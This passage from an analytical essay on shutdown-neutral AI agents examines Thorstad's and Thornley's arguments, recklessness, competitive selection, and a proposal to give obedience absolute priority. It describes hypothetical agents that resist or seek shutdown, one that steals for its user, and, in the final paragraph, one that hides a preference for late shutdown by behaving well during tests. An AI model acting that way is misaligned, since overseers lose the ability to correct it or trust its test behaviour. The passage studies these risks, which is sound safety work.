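Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he ends up in jail, he would rather have kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case about paying a shady character to protect a car, and replies that the two kinds of agent have different preferences. The tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the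 user may still be worse off, since they may well prefer the 100 coins.

In Thorstad's example, each option fixes how long the agent will run, and Thornley does not expect deployed agents to choose at random between such options. After deployment, the drawback takes a different form, which Thornley calls recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It has a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100 if it works, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late.

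Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law. If this lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent works instead of stealing. The remedy is harder to apply when people might shut an agent down for many different reasons. An ordinary agent has a general reason to avoid upsetting people, because it would lose its future earnings if they shut it down, but a neutral agent needs a separate preference against each kind of behaviour that would lead them to do so.

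This disadvantage is limited, however. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown, and a neutral robot still takes care to avoid it. Suppose the robot will shut down at step five whatever happens. Crossing a busy road immediately gives it an equal chance of doing four units of work or none, an average of two. It waits for a gap in the traffic instead, because that lets it do three.

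Competition could select against neutral agents for their lower performance, even if nobody exploits their preference gaps. A customer comparing two legal assistants would see an average score of 5.5 from the one that writes the script and 5.1 from the neutral one, and might choose the first without having heard of preference gaps. This difference can arise in any job that goes better with more time, if an agent can get that time. Where such jobs are common, competition could remove neutral agents.

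Developers can make those jobs rarer. If people decide how long the assistant runs, and give it more time when the work justifies it, neither version has to obtain extra time itself, and a neutral one loses little. The customer may also value an assistant that stops when told to. As Thorstad argues, how much performance is worth giving up for this depends on how likely other AI systems are to resist shutdown when it matters. If they usually stop when clearly told to, customers have little reason to accept a lower score.

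### Gaps in the user's preferences

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* studies an AI assistant whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it infers from her choices. The preference gaps are hers rather than the assistant's, and the assistant has to learn them. It can act on its own judgement, do nothing, or refer a decision to her, in which case she may switch it off. An assistant that is too sure of what she wants, and thinks she chooses badly, has less reason to consult her.

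When developers ask people to compare answers to help train a language model, they usually require them to choose one. Someone with a preference gap between the answers may choose differently the next time, and an assistant that assumes complete preferences will treat this as an error. It would see the man who picks teaching on Monday and the bakery on Tuesday as unreliable in decisions about his own career. The paper therefore proposes dropping the assumption that people's preferences are complete. The pressure towards completeness here comes from how developers collect data, and it exists even if nobody is exploiting anyone.

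For shutdown, the paper gives obedience infinite priority over the task instead of relying on preference gaps. The assistant compares two futures by obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. This ranking can be complete and transitive, which would leave no gap for selection to close. No ordinary utility function can represent it, because no finite number is large enough to stand for the value of obedience. A reward can only approximate the ranking. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 outweighs it. An assistant that had the exact ranking might also neglect its work, since it would give up any amount of work for a slightly better chance of obeying.

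### Resisting, seeking or balancing on an edge

If selection did close the gap in a POST-agent, the result would depend on where the agent came to rank early shutdown. Suppose it now regards a certain early shutdown as exactly as good as a late one in which it makes $5, and maximises its average on that scale. It has a chance to raise the probability of whichever time it prefers from 10% to 90%:

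| Money made if shutdown comes late | Preferred shutdown | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | Late | $2.40 |
| $5.01 | Late | 0.8 cents |
| $5 | Neither | Nothing |
| $2 | Early | $2.40 |

In the first two rows, the agent resists shutdown if it can do so cheaply enough, and in the last it tries to bring shutdown about. It does neither only when the amount is exactly $5, and a one-cent difference is enough to change that.

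Whether the agent comes to prefer early or late shutdown depends on what developers reward. Rewarding total output favours late shutdown, because longer runs usually produce more. Penalising slow work could favour early shutdown. DReST favours neither, but it has this effect only while developers keep using it.

The gap might also close only partly. An agent could waver between early and late shutdown when the difference in earnings is under $1,000, and reliably choose the late one when it is larger. Such an agent would pass any test with small stakes but resist shutdown when it had the most to gain. The experiments by Cullen and colleagues hint at this. DReST reduced the models' payments by 17 to 27 percentage points when paying brought only a small gain, but by 5 to 20 points on the main test, where the gains were often larger.

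Thornley proposes fixing most of a neutral agent's faults by shutting it down and retraining it. This works only while the agent remains neutral, so developers would have to check that the preference gap is still there after every round of further training, with both large and small stakes. An agent that had come to prefer early shutdown might reveal this by misbehaving until someone pressed the shutdown button, but one that had come to prefer late shutdown would have a reason to hide it by behaving well during the test.
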